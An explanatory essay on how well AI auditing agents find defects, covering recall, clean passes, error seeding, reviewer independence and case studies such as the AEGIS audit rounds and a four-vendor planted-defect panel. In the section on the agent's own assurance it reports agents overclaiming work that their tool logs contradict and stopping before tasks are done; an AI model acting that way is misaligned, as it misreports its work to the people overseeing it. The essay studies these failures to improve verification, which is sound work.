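# Independent verification of what AI auditors find and miss

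## What it means for an AI auditor to have found everything

An AI auditing agent is a language model that inspects a piece of work and reports its defects, using tools to open files, search them and often run code. The work, or artifact, may be a program, a set of specifications or another AI model. The builder is the person or model that produced it. Programmers have checked one another's work for decades, a practice known as inspection or code review. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) justifies using models for this job on the practical ground that human reviewers can't keep up with seven interlinked specifications that change every week.

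Such audits often end with a statement that nothing important remains to be found. People rely on that statement when they ship the program or stop looking. Whether they should depends on exactly what it means and whether anyone has tested it.

### What the agent hands back

Suppose a town library runs a small program that e-mails people whose books are overdue. The program has four files. `policy.md` holds the librarians' rules: a loan lasts 21 days, and a fine stops growing at five euros. `loans.py` records the loans and works out the fines, `reminders.py` sends the e-mails, and `README.md` explains how to install everything. An auditing agent gets a checklist (compare the code with the policy, compare the names that different files use for the same data, look for contradictions). It opens files, runs some searches and returns this:

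| File and line | Finding | Severity | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reminders.py`, 18 | Reads a field called `return_by`, but `loans.py` saves that date as `due_date`, so nobody ever gets a reminder | High | Use `due_date` in both files |
| `loans.py`, 42 | Loan period is 14 days; the policy gives 21 | Medium | Change 14 to 21 |
| `reminders.py`, 60 | May send mail to an empty address | Medium | Check the address first |
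| `README.md`, 7 | Names version 2.1; the program is at 2.3 | Low | Update the number |

Under the table the agent adds that no other significant issues remain.

Each row is a finding, which is one defect that an auditor reports. A finding may be real or a false alarm. Three of these four are real, but the one about empty addresses is a false alarm because `loans.py` does not register a borrower without an e-mail address.

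An invented case can come with a complete list of its defects, which real audits lack. This program has six, and the agent missed three of them. `loans.py` doesn't cap fines at five euros, the README gives an old phone number, and `reminders.py` would also send reminders to people who returned their books on the last day. Nobody has noticed this last defect because the script currently sends no reminders at all.

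Recall is the share of existing defects that the auditor reports, here three of six, or 50%. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real defects, here three of four, or 75%. An agent that flagged every line of every file would have perfect recall but would be useless. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) therefore reports recall together with the share of correct code that the same auditor flagged.

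Severity is a grade for how much harm a defect could do. In Calboreanu's rubric, silent failures in the running program and mismatches between a file that writes data and a file that reads it are "high", behaviour that departs from the documentation is "medium", and cosmetic slips are "low". CrossAudit, the auditing system Dong studies, has only two grades, blocker and advisory. Both schemes require judgement. The missing cap on fines contradicts a documented rule, so it might well be medium under Calboreanu's rubric, but a borrower fined forty euros over a paperback would grade it higher. "All important defects" has no fixed meaning until someone writes down what counts as important, preferably before the audit.

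### Four claims in one closing line

The agent's last sentence could mean any of these, in rising order of strength:

1. The reported findings are real.
2. This auditor finds a known share of defects of this kind.
3. Few defects remain.
4. The auditor found every important defect.

Anyone can check whether the findings are real by taking them one at a time. For example, a reader can check one by opening `loans.py` at line 42 and comparing the number there with the policy. Each check needs only the finding and the files it names, and four checks cover all the findings.

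To measure recall, the share of defects that an auditor finds, a tester needs a list of defects that doesn't depend on what the auditor reported. In practice such lists are partial. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of automated audits of the tests that researchers use to score AI agents, measures coverage against defects that a benchmark's authors had confirmed, and it acknowledges that more may exist. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with rule violations that the researchers inserted, which give ground truth only for the coded rules. So a recall figure applies only to a particular kind of defect in a particular kind of artifact. If an auditor had good recall on mismatched field names, the library still wouldn't know much about how well it finds missing fine caps.

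If an auditor's recall is known reliably, we can roughly estimate how many defects it missed. An auditor with 50% recall that reports three real defects has probably missed about three more, since the estimated total is 3 / 0.5 = 6.

A clean pass, meaning a complete audit round with no findings, can occur even when defects remain. If an auditor catches each of an artifact's *k* defects independently with probability *r*, the chance of a clean pass is (1 − *r*)^*k*. With *r* = 0.3, an artifact with three defects has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of a clean pass.

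The formula also treats every miss as bad luck, and some misses aren't. A blind spot is a kind of defect that a given auditor misses every time, as opposed to one it misses by chance. For a blind spot *r* is zero, so the auditor returns a clean pass however many such defects there are, and running it again changes nothing. For a while the two kinds of miss look the same from outside: a defect that an auditor has missed three times may still turn up on the fourth attempt. (Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, uses "blind spot" more narrowly, for defects that one reviewing model misses and another catches.)

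Nobody can check the claim that an auditor found every important defect against the auditor's report, because the claim concerns what is absent from the report. Confirming the reported findings doesn't prove it, however many there are, and a single overlooked important defect would refute it. In *The Humble Programmer*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1972) made the same complaint about testing, which he called effective for showing the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". His remedy was for the programmer to build the program and the proof of its correctness together.

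There are exceptions, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function that takes two yes-or-no inputs has only four possible cases, and a tester who tries all four has shown that it contains no bug. Similarly, the library could use a short script to compare every field name one file writes with every field name another file reads, which can establish that no mismatched names remain. The script would not detect the fines, because, in Dong's account, a deterministic check catches exactly what its author wrote it to catch. Exhaustive checks therefore justify statements about absence for defects that somebody has already thought to define.

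### Confirming findings and measuring misses

If a librarian reviews the agent's four findings and removes the false alarm, precision rises from 75% to 100%. Recall stays at 50% because nobody has looked for the problems the agent missed, such as the uncapped fines. If the librarian rejected a real finding by mistake, recall would fall.

A test run that reproduces the missing reminders shows only that this one finding is real, and the same holds no matter who or what confirms it. CrossAudit records a finding as *verified* if code produced it and can reproduce it, and as *raised* if it rests on a model's reading alone. These labels are useful for judging a finding, but they don't help with defects for which no finding exists, though a report full of verified findings will probably make readers trust the closing line more.

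*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for building and checking the programs that grade AI agents, checks the auditor's findings separately from what it misses. A second agent, the refuter, sees only a finding and the source code, and tries to refute the finding. To learn about misses, the researchers ran a separate control in which they gave the auditor one grading program with a planted defect and another written to be correct. A single planted defect can reveal an auditor that finds nothing, but it isn't enough to estimate the share of defects an auditor finds.

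Testers have three main ways to learn more about what an auditor misses. They can plant known errors and count how many the auditor reports. They can repeat the audit and see whether further rounds keep finding defects that earlier rounds missed. They can also apply the unchanged method to projects that weren't used to develop it.

### Why the agent's own assurance is weak evidence

An agent can also state that it was thorough, but the statement takes almost no effort to produce and may be false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use the word *overclaiming* for a final response that claims work the agent's own record contradicts, such as reading a file that it never opened. A reviewer can identify overclaiming by comparing the final response with the log of tool calls, without knowing what the agent intended.

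They suggest training as a possible cause, though they did not test this. If graders reward reports that look complete and can't see whether the work was done, an auditor may score worse for admitting a gap than for hiding it. On easy tasks, an auditor that reports the work as done has usually done it, so training doesn't distinguish between the two. On long, tedious tasks, doing the work takes much more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little.

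An agent can also miss a great deal without making a false statement. It may stop too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that go idle, as if finished, before they have met the terms of their task. An agent may also fixate on its first hypothesis. For example, after finding one wrong loan period, the library's agent could spend the rest of its session checking dates and never get to the fines.

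The auditor may also review files separately when it needs to compare them. Calboreanu points out that reviewing one file at a time cannot, by construction, detect a mismatch between files. The names `due_date` in `loans.py` and `return_by` in `reminders.py` are each fine in their own file, but the mismatch between them stops every reminder. An agent that reviewed each file alone could truthfully say it had read all four and still have had no chance of finding the defect.

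An auditor can also miss errors that stem from assumptions it shares with the builder. If a model wrote `loans.py` on the assumption that a fine grows until the book is returned, the same model may overlook the missing cap when it audits the file. Calboreanu, who ran nine rounds of audits on one system until a round found nothing, acknowledges this limit. Models of one family had both written and inspected the specifications, so the clean round showed that the specifications were consistent from that family's viewpoint but did not establish that they were correct.

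Some designers don't let the agent decide when to stop. They use an external checkpoint, where someone or something outside the auditing loop must check the work before it counts as finished. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), a task is done only when a gate, meaning a separate check, has recorded a verdict, and the working agent's own claim has no effect. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) lists four things a model needs before it can act as such a verifier, none of which it gets from an instruction to review its own work: fixed terms for what counts as evidence, access to proof from outside the model or from its tools, a record of failed attempts that nobody can alter, and the authority to keep the task open.

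A checkpoint can still miss any error its test doesn't cover. *Bounded Loops* claims only that the verdict came from the gate, not that work which passes the gate is correct. If the library's gate checks only that a reminder e-mail arrives, it will miss the uncapped fines.

### Independence of context, model and organisation

People who call a check "independent" may mean quite different things by it.

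Independence of context means that the reviewer works in a fresh session and sees the artifact without the conversation that produced it. Song writes the difference as P(findings | artifact) versus P(findings | artifact, *G*), where *G* is the transcript of that conversation. A model that reviews its work in the same conversation still has all its earlier reasoning in its context, so it may anchor on that reasoning and tend to defend what it wrote.

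Model independence means that a different model does the review, usually one from another developer. CrossAudit refuses to run if its configuration names the same vendor for builder and auditor. The rationale is that models with different training may have different blind spots. Song cautions that a different developer guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors, so whether the blind spots differ needs to be measured.

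Organisational independence means that a separate party with different interests does the checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework". A company that wants to release a product has reason to press its safety staff to narrow the scope of their checks or sign off early. Even without pressure, a cohesive team can talk itself out of its doubts.

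Long before language models, the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, written about the Space Shuttle's software, divided a checking team's independence into technical, financial and managerial parts. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development and use their own tools where possible, because a shared tool can hide the same error from both teams. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control the checkers' budget. Managerial independence means the checkers decide which parts of the system to examine, with what techniques and on what schedule. This matters a good deal for a claim that nothing important remains to be found, because a developer who chooses which files are checked can leave out the faulty one without lying.

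An auditor can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. A fresh session of the builder's own model is independent only in context. The library's programmer could bring in another developer's model but still write that model's checklist, leaving out fines. An outside firm might have its own budget and questions but run the same model that wrote the code.

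## Nine rounds of auditing on one system, until a round found nothing

AEGIS is a production system at the Swift Group, an American company, in which seven AI agents work through a backlog of software tasks. The company calls each agent's job a lane. Lane 2 scans the code for problems, Lane 3 sorts the problems and picks a way to fix each one, Lane 4 changes the code, and Lane 6 checks the result. Anthropic's Claude runs all seven lanes, following a specification in ordinary language for each. The specifications and a shared contract on how the lanes may handle tickets in Jira, a task-tracking program, total 7,152 lines in eight files. A wrong field name in one of these files can stop the pipeline, just as it can in a program.

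Calboreanu had these files audited over about five weeks in April and May 2026. Claude models had written the specifications and also inspected them. In each round, one to three agents in fresh sessions used a seven-item checklist covering version numbers, data passed between lanes, Jira permissions, ticket labels, the number of lanes, schedules, and contradictions within a file. They reported their findings with line numbers. Repairs followed each round and were checked with a text search before the next began.

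| Round | Files an agent read together | Defects found | Of these, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1–2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2–3 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The early rounds found mostly housekeeping errors, such as stale version numbers, references to Lane 2's former power to create tickets, and passages that left out the newly added Lane 7. By the end of round 3, the audit had found 35 of the eventual 51 defects (69%), but none of the five high-severity ones. By the end of round 6, it had found 46 defects but still missed three of the high-severity ones, so stopping then because the count of new defects was falling would have been too early.

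Calboreanu alone graded the severity of the defects and rated five of them high, all mismatches in the data passed between lanes. A panel of models regraded 18 of the defects from their descriptions and agreed with the original grade 72% of the time. Whatever their grades, the five mismatches are the defects most likely to break the pipeline without anyone noticing.

### The mismatch that round 8 found

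Lane 3 passes Lane 4 a list of problems to fix, the `fix_queue`. Each entry has an urgency number, and Lane 4 is supposed to start with the highest. Before round 8, Lane 3's specification called that number `priority_score`, while Lane 4's called it `fix_priority`. Lane 4 would therefore have looked for a field that Lane 3 never wrote. Calboreanu thinks this could plausibly have produced an empty sorting result with no error message, but did not measure whether it ever did. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes both lanes as using `priority_score` after the repair.

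This is the same kind of defect as `due_date` and `return_by` in the library's program. Each name is fine in its own file, so more rounds of reading single files, as in the first two rounds, would not have revealed it. The counts fit this explanation, because agents found no mismatch between lanes until round 4, when they first compared the file that produces a piece of data with the file that consumes it.

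The agents in rounds 6 and 7 could read all eight files together but did not report this mismatch. The alignment of fields in the same `fix_queue` had already been dealt with in round 4. Either agents in several rounds overlooked the mismatch or a repair introduced it, and the published record doesn't show which.

### Why the counts rose as well as fell

The number of defects found rose in three rounds, from 8 to 12 in round 3, from 2 to 8 in round 5 and from 1 to 4 in round 7. Calboreanu offers two explanations, which could both be true.

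Some repairs exposed inconsistencies that the original errors had masked, or made correct passages elsewhere wrong. In round 5, for example, a repair removed the setting `fallback_enabled: true` from Lane 2's configuration. This made a change history entry that mentioned the fallback queue incorrect, which was found in round 6.

The other explanation is that the audit itself widened. Agents went from reading one file to reading eight, and their instructions improved as Calboreanu learned what to look for. If so, the defects found later had been there from the start, but the earlier agents could not have found them.

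The design can't separate these because the text and the audit method changed together. If Calboreanu had kept the method fixed, a rise in the count would have pointed to the repairs as the cause. Running the final method once on the original files would have shown how many of the later defects a wide audit could find immediately. Calboreanu acknowledges doing neither. Chance may also have affected the counts, because a model can return different findings from the same files and each round ran only once. A test for a downward trend gives *p* = 0.008, but it assumes that the rounds were independent, which they were not.

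The step from round 6 to round 7 is the most informative part of the series. In round 6, agents found only one defect, the outdated entry in the change history. Correcting that entry is unlikely to have created all four defects found in round 7. Agents looked more closely at change histories and example data in round 7, which may explain why they found some of the four. But two were mismatches between lanes, and agents had been comparing lanes since round 4. The round 6 agents read every file, but if all five defects from rounds 7 and 8 were already present, they found only one defect out of six.

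### How often repairs create new defects

Human programmers also make faulty fixes. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes to large operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs in released versions were incorrect. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* traces sequences in which fixing one bug introduces a second, and fixing the second introduces a third.

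The measured rate at which AI agents introduce new failures when repairing bugs varies a lot with the model and the counting method. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared coding agents on bugs that need changes in several places to fix. Claude Code introduced new failures in 7 of 404 repairs (1.7%), and Qwen Code did so in 41 of 396 (10.4%).

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied models that repeatedly repaired files describing cloud infrastructure. After each attempt, a scanner checked the files against security rules and returned the errors to the model, for up to five repairs. In 13.8% of scenarios, at least one rule that had passed later failed. On a stricter count, the figure is 3.3%. The two counts differ mostly on files with several resources of one type. If two storage buckets are encrypted and a repair leaves one unencrypted, the looser count records a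 regression, but the strict count does not because the rule still passes for the other bucket. Agyekum and Santos regard the strict figure as the defensible one and most of the other regressions as measurement artefacts. But the strict count omits real losses of protection, such as the unencrypted bucket, so the true rate is probably between the two. More than a third of the regressions on the looser count disappeared in later repairs. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, are now old.

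Newer models still break working code when they make repairs. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. In one version of the test, an agent whose work failed hidden checks was told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair it. This raised the share of completed sequences by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also raised the share of sequences in which something that had worked stopped working, by 3 to 9 points.

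In an audit loop, every round with findings leads to repairs that nobody has audited yet. Only a round without findings leaves the text as the auditor read it, which is a good reason to require one at the end. In AEGIS, repairs followed each of the first eight rounds, so every round inspected a different version and the final text was audited only once.

### What the clean ninth round shows

Calboreanu distinguishes specifications that are consistent, within the limits of the checklist, from specifications that are correct. Suppose both lanes used the name `priority_score`, and both specifications told Lane 4 to begin with the lowest number. The files would agree, but the agents would fix the least urgent problems first. A checklist that only tests whether files agree would not catch this. Calboreanu recommends testing the running system as well, but does not report whether the 51 repairs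 made it work better.

The evidence also comes from one system and one author, who ran the study, sorted the defects into categories and graded them. Calboreanu works for the Swift Group, which holds commercial licensing rights to products built on AEGIS. He declares this and states that the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Outsiders can read the anonymised list of defects and the checklist, and try the method on a small invented specification. They can't re-audit the AEGIS files, which customer contracts keep private, and nobody independent has checked whether defects remain in the files that passed round 9. The paper also gives no count of false alarms for the nine rounds, so the precision of these audits is unknown. These limits don't make the counts suspect, and the paper is unusually frank about its weak points.

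Calboreanu stopped after one clean pass because another full round would have taken substantial resources and the system was in production, but recommends two clean passes in a row for anyone repeating the study.

If *p* is the chance that one round finds a particular defect, the chance of a clean pass over *k* remaining defects is (1 − *p*)^*k*, as before. For *m* clean passes in a row over unchanged text, the probability is (1 − *p*)^(*km*). With a single remaining defect the figures look like this:

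| Chance *p* of finding it in one round | Missed by one round | Missed by two rounds | Missed by three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 1/3 | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rate in the first row matches a later test on the small invented specification, in which Claude found a planted mismatch between two lanes in two of three runs. At that rate, one pass would miss the defect one time in three, and two passes would both miss it one time in nine. But three runs are too few to estimate the true rate well, and the invented specification had only 114 lines, compared with 7,152 in AEGIS. If the mismatch found in round 8 of the AEGIS audit was present throughout, the auditor missed it in rounds 6 and 7 and found it on the third full reading, which suggests a rate nearer to 1/3. At that rate, the auditor would need eight clean passes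 in a row to bring the chance of missing the defect below 5%.

A clean pass is much stronger evidence against many remaining defects than against one. If five defects remain and a pass has an independent *p* = 2/3 chance of finding each, the probability of a clean pass is (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%. A clean pass can therefore rule out several fairly visible defects but leave doubt about a single hard-to-find one.

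The percentages in the table are the chance of a clean pass if a defect remains. A reader of a clean report needs to know the chance that a defect remains after a clean pass, which also depends on how likely they thought a defect was beforehand. Suppose it was equally likely that one defect or none remained, with *p* = 2/3 and no false alarms. One clean pass lowers the chance of a remaining defect from 50% to 25%, and a second lowers it to 10%. If the defect is in a blind spot (*p* = 0), the chance stays at 50% after any number of clean rounds.

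All of this assumes that *p* is the same for every defect and that each round is a fresh draw. Real defects differ, and a result from Cuadron and Gupta shows how much that can matter, although it concerns repair rather than audit. They repeatedly told two models that their work had failed, without saying why, so each model had to find its own mistakes. After one round the models had repaired about 30% of the failures. If every failure had had the same 30% chance in each round, eight rounds would have repaired 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. The actual figure was 54% to 59%, and no round after the fourth added more than three percentage points. The models fixed the easy mistakes early, and the remaining ones were close to the bottom row of the table. Telling the models once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling them only that their work had failed.

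### Fourteen security audits of one program

AEGIS provides no way to tell what problems remained after its last clean round, but a September 2026 study makes that check possible for other programs. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten well-known Linux command-line programs from their manuals, without access to the original code. Agents in fresh sessions then audited the programs in two ways. They first compared each program with its manual, repeating the audit until the auditor returned the verdict "accept". They then looked for security defects, stopping when a report contained no findings of high or medium severity, or after 20 audits.

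This stopping rule is looser than the one for AEGIS because low-severity findings, such as dead code, could remain. It is stricter about repairs because after each security fix, the program went back through the comparison with the manual before the next security audit, in case the fix had broken something.

The smallest programs needed one or two security rounds. The agents' version of `make`, a tool that builds software from source code, was about 14,400 lines long and needed fourteen. It also went through more than 20 rounds of comparison with the manual and passed all the tests the agents had written for it, but it could still build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues discovered this by trying it on real software, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages such as PostgreSQL and SQLite. Adding the missing features took roughly another week.

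The account of the individual rounds shows several ways an audit loop can go wrong. `less`, a program for paging through text, accepted eleven command-line options but ignored them. These defects survived four audit rounds and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. If each round has probability *p* = 2/3 of finding a defect, the defect will survive four rounds about one time in 81. A large program could have an occasional survivor by chance, but eleven of the same kind suggest that the auditors weren't checking for that kind of defect.

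The auditors also missed other instances of faults they had already found. One round on `less` fixed a file-descriptor leak, in which a program opens files and never releases them. The next round found the same fault in three more places, and another turned up two rounds after that. Shafique and colleagues suggest that an auditor who finds one such defect should immediately search for others like it. That seems to require less work than running more general rounds.

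False alarms can do damage in a loop that repairs whatever the auditor reports. In `grep`, which searches text, an auditor wrongly concluded that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. An agent made the change. The next auditor reread the manual and had the change reversed, so the extra round was needed only to undo a mistake from an earlier one.

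After the audits, Shafique and colleagues ran fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or mutated input and records whether it crashes or hangs. They had kept it out of the audits so that the agents couldn't prepare for it. It exposed five failures in the agents' ten programs, compared with 19 in the human-written versions. Three of the five came from older software libraries that the programs relied on. The other two were computations so slow that they amounted to hangs.

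A few defects remained when the security audits ended, but fuzz testing found no memory errors in the code that the agents had written themselves. The audits, which had targeted memory errors, may be part of the reason. Nobody fuzzed the programs before the audits, so it's hard to say how much they helped. Fuzz testing also detects only crashes and hangs, so a version of `make` that exited with an error instead of building the Linux kernel would pass.

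## Planting known defects and giving them to four vendors' models

Neither AEGIS nor the rewritten Linux programs came with a complete list of their defects, so nobody could work out what share the auditors had found. A tester can get such a list through what programmers call error seeding, which means planting defects in a copy of the work without telling the auditor where they are.

Programmers had the idea of planting known defects long before language models. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg, who wrote about the psychology of programming, proposed it as a way to curb programmers' overconfidence. He took it from SAGE, an American air-defence network that did the same to keep its radar operators alert. Harlan Mills then turned it into a way to estimate how many errors a program contains. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 US Air Force report, credits Mills with the suggestion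 and compares it to a wildlife census, in which a biologist estimates how many fish live in a lake by releasing marked fish and later checking what share of a catch is marked.

### Estimating the total from the planted defects

Suppose a tester plants *S* defects, and the auditor finds *s* of them along with *n* real ones. The auditor's recall on the planted defects is *s* / *S*. If its recall on real defects is the same, the work contains about *n* × *S* / *s* real defects. A testing guide from the National Bureau of Standards, then the US standards agency, gives this formula and credits it to Mills.

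If the librarians had planted four errors in their reminder program, and the agent had reported two of them along with its three real findings, the estimate would have been 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, which happens to be right. If the agent had reported three of the planted errors, the estimate would have been 4, and if it had reported only one, 12. With so few planted errors, finding one more or one fewer by chance changes the estimate a great deal.

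Mills also asked how confident a tester can be that a program has no real errors when a search finds every planted error and nothing else. If a program contains one real error and five planted ones, all equally easy to find, the real one is equally likely to take any of six places in the order of discovery. A search that stops at the last planted error misses the real one only if it comes last. The search would therefore find it five times in six, which gives 83% confidence. With 99 planted errors, the confidence is 99%. More generally, if the search finds all *S* planted errors and no more than *E* real ones, the confidence that the program has at most *E* real errors is *S* / (*S* + *E* + 1). Nine planted errors give only 45% confidence that there are at most ten real ones.

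### Five defects, four models, three runs each

Calboreanu's nine rounds on AEGIS left open whether Claude, which had both written and audited the specifications, was missing defects that other models would find. To test this, Calboreanu planted five defects in ATLAS, a small invented specification for a pipeline that sorts incoming requests. ATLAS has four files and about 114 lines in total. The planted defects came from five of the seven categories he had used for the AEGIS defects.

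Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each received the same copy, along with the AEGIS checklist and severity rubric, but not the answers or the names of the planted categories. Each model audited it three times. A planted defect counted as found if at least one finding cited the right files and identified the problem, even if the model put it in a different category.

| Model | Planted defects found, mean of 5 | What it missed | Other findings per run |
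|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | Nothing | 0.67 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.67 | A mismatch in the data passed between lanes, in one run | 1.33 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.00 | Nothing | 0 |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 4.00 | An outdated reference to Jira, in all three runs | 0 |

The checklist works with some models other than Claude, at least on a short text, but not with all of them. In a pilot, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the mismatch between lanes every time.

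The last column counts findings that matched no planted defect. Calboreanu calls them spurious but adds that most pointed to real inconsistencies. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a test of models on planted security flaws, has the same problem. Its scoring treats the original code as free of flaws, so a model loses marks for finding one that was already there.

These extra findings also make the perfect scores less impressive. GPT-5.5 and Claude reported a total of six over three runs each, and Gemini reported none. If even one of the six was a real defect, Gemini failed to report it in all three runs while scoring five out of five on the planted defects. Gemini may have detected the defect but omitted it as too trivial.

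### How much a perfect score on five defects can establish

The arithmetic here is short. If an auditor finds each defect independently with probability *r*, it finds all five with probability *r*^5. For *r* = 0.55 that is about 5%. A perfect score on five planted defects is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall as low as 55%. The same calculation for larger numbers gives:

| Planted defects, all found | Lowest recall compatible with the result at 95% confidence |
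|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

To show that an auditor's recall is at least 95%, a tester needs to plant 59 defects if the auditor finds them all, or 93 if it misses one.

Running each model three times shows how reliably it finds the same five defects, but doesn't test it on any more defects. Grok, for example, made 12 of 15 possible detections, and all three misses were of one defect. GPT-5.5 made all 15 possible detections. The lowest recall compatible with that result would be 82% only if the detections were of 15 separate defects.

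Fifty-nine defects would also need a much longer text. At the density Calboreanu used in ATLAS, about one defect every 23 lines, they would need about 1,350 lines. At the density Claude found in AEGIS, about seven per thousand lines, they would need about 8,300 lines, more than AEGIS has. A tester could spread them over many small specifications instead, but the result would then apply only to small specifications.

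### Whether planted defects are as hard to find as real ones

The larger numbers help only if planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of planted defects but only 45% of real ones. If it reports nine real defects, Mills's formula gives a total of ten, so the tester expects one more when there are actually eleven more.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports an early experiment that gave mixed support for the assumption that planted errors are roughly like real ones. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, made 408 versions with one planted error each, and measured how long a version ran on average before it failed. Some planted errors were very hard to expose, and so were some of the programmers' own, which supported the assumption. But planted errors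 of the same type varied widely in how hard they were to expose, and occasionally a planted error corrected a real one.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of real and planted bugs for AI reviewers. It tested 12 models on short pieces of code that describe digital circuits. For 42 of the circuits, there were two faulty versions, one with a bug that a code-writing model had really made and the other with a bug planted by changing a single operator. Each model judged every version, which gave 504 judgements for each kind of bug. The models missed the real bug in 28 judgements (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models did worse on the real bugs.

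Mills's formula applied to these totals gives 476 × 504 / 495, or about 485 real bugs, so a tester would expect about nine misses, but there were 28. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is a single visible oddity, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. This seems plausible to me for auditing in general, but the experiment didn't test it.

Some of the high recall in this test also came from models rejecting circuits too readily, as they rejected more than a fifth of the correct versions of these circuits. Such models can also flag a faulty circuit for the wrong reason. On Mahmud's full set of 114 circuits, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty versions but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Calboreanu avoided this problem by counting a finding only if it identified the planted defect.

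Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much wider gap. They scored reviews of code changes by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1. Their best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the typical change with a planted bug was 5 lines long, compared with 117 for a real one. For the real changes, the researchers also counted every line changed in a bug fix as the location of a bug, although some of those edits only tidied the code. The gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of planting itself, and a better reason to doubt that scores on short texts carry over to long ones.

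ATLAS is also short, with 30 lines in a typical file, while half the files in AEGIS have more than 900. Calboreanu found a similar density of cross-references in the two, about 10 per hundred lines in ATLAS and 13 in AEGIS. But ATLAS names only five different data fields and similar elements, while AEGIS names 76. An auditor who compared every name with every other would have 10 pairs to check in ATLAS and 2,850 in AEGIS. Calboreanu warns against applying the defect counts from one to the other.

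A planted defect may also be recognizable as planted. *Beyond Single Bugs* warns that inserted flaws can bring sudden changes of style, which a model might notice without understanding the flaw. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plant harmless decoys to waste the time of agents looking for security holes. They rewrite each decoy in the project's naming style because inserted code can look out of place. One remedy is to grade planted defects for realism, as *BuggyMLE* (2026) does for bugs in machine-learning code. Its lowest grade covers open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it, and its highest grades cover bugs that closely resemble honest mistakes. Recall on the highest grades would be a better guide to how well a model finds real defects than average recall across all grades.

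### Whether the panel rules out shared blind spots

Calboreanu calls the panel's results "direct evidence against the shared-blind-spot hypothesis for this fixture" (ATLAS). He argues that if the models shared blind spots, the other three would have missed the same defects as Claude, and they didn't.

This argument treats two different worries as one. The first is that all models miss the same things, in which case adding vendors wouldn't help. The second, which AEGIS raised, is that Claude overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. If the second worry is justified, other vendors' models should find defects that Claude misses. The panel produced one example, the mismatch that Claude missed in one of three runs and the other three models always found. That is weak evidence for the second worry, but it is not evidence against it.

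The choice of defects is a bigger problem. Calboreanu drew up his seven categories after the audit, by sorting the 51 defects that Claude had reported. Any kind of defect in AEGIS that Claude could not find would be missing from those 51, so it would have no category and no planted example. The panel showed that other models also find the kinds of defect Claude finds, but it had almost no chance of exposing a kind that Claude never finds.

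The near-perfect scores also leave little room for differences between the models. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and defect, the model detected the defect in every run. Calboreanu points out that the four models together found all five defects, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini each found all five alone. Harder defects might have revealed differences between the models, or a defect that all four missed.

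Calboreanu can reply that even this easy set exposed a miss specific to one vendor. Grok missed the outdated Jira reference all three times, so anyone relying on Grok alone would have been left with the defect. That is a fair point, and it shows that planted defects can reveal a weakness with very few examples.

Whether Grok has a true blind spot here is less certain. An auditor that found this defect half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of missing it in all three runs, if the runs were independent. They may not have been. Calboreanu set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero wherever the model allowed it. GPT-5.5 and Claude didn't allow it, so Grok's three runs were probably more alike than theirs. On the other hand, when Mahmud sampled three models five times each with the temperature turned up, all five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94%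 of the items, so repeated errors of this sort do seem to be common.

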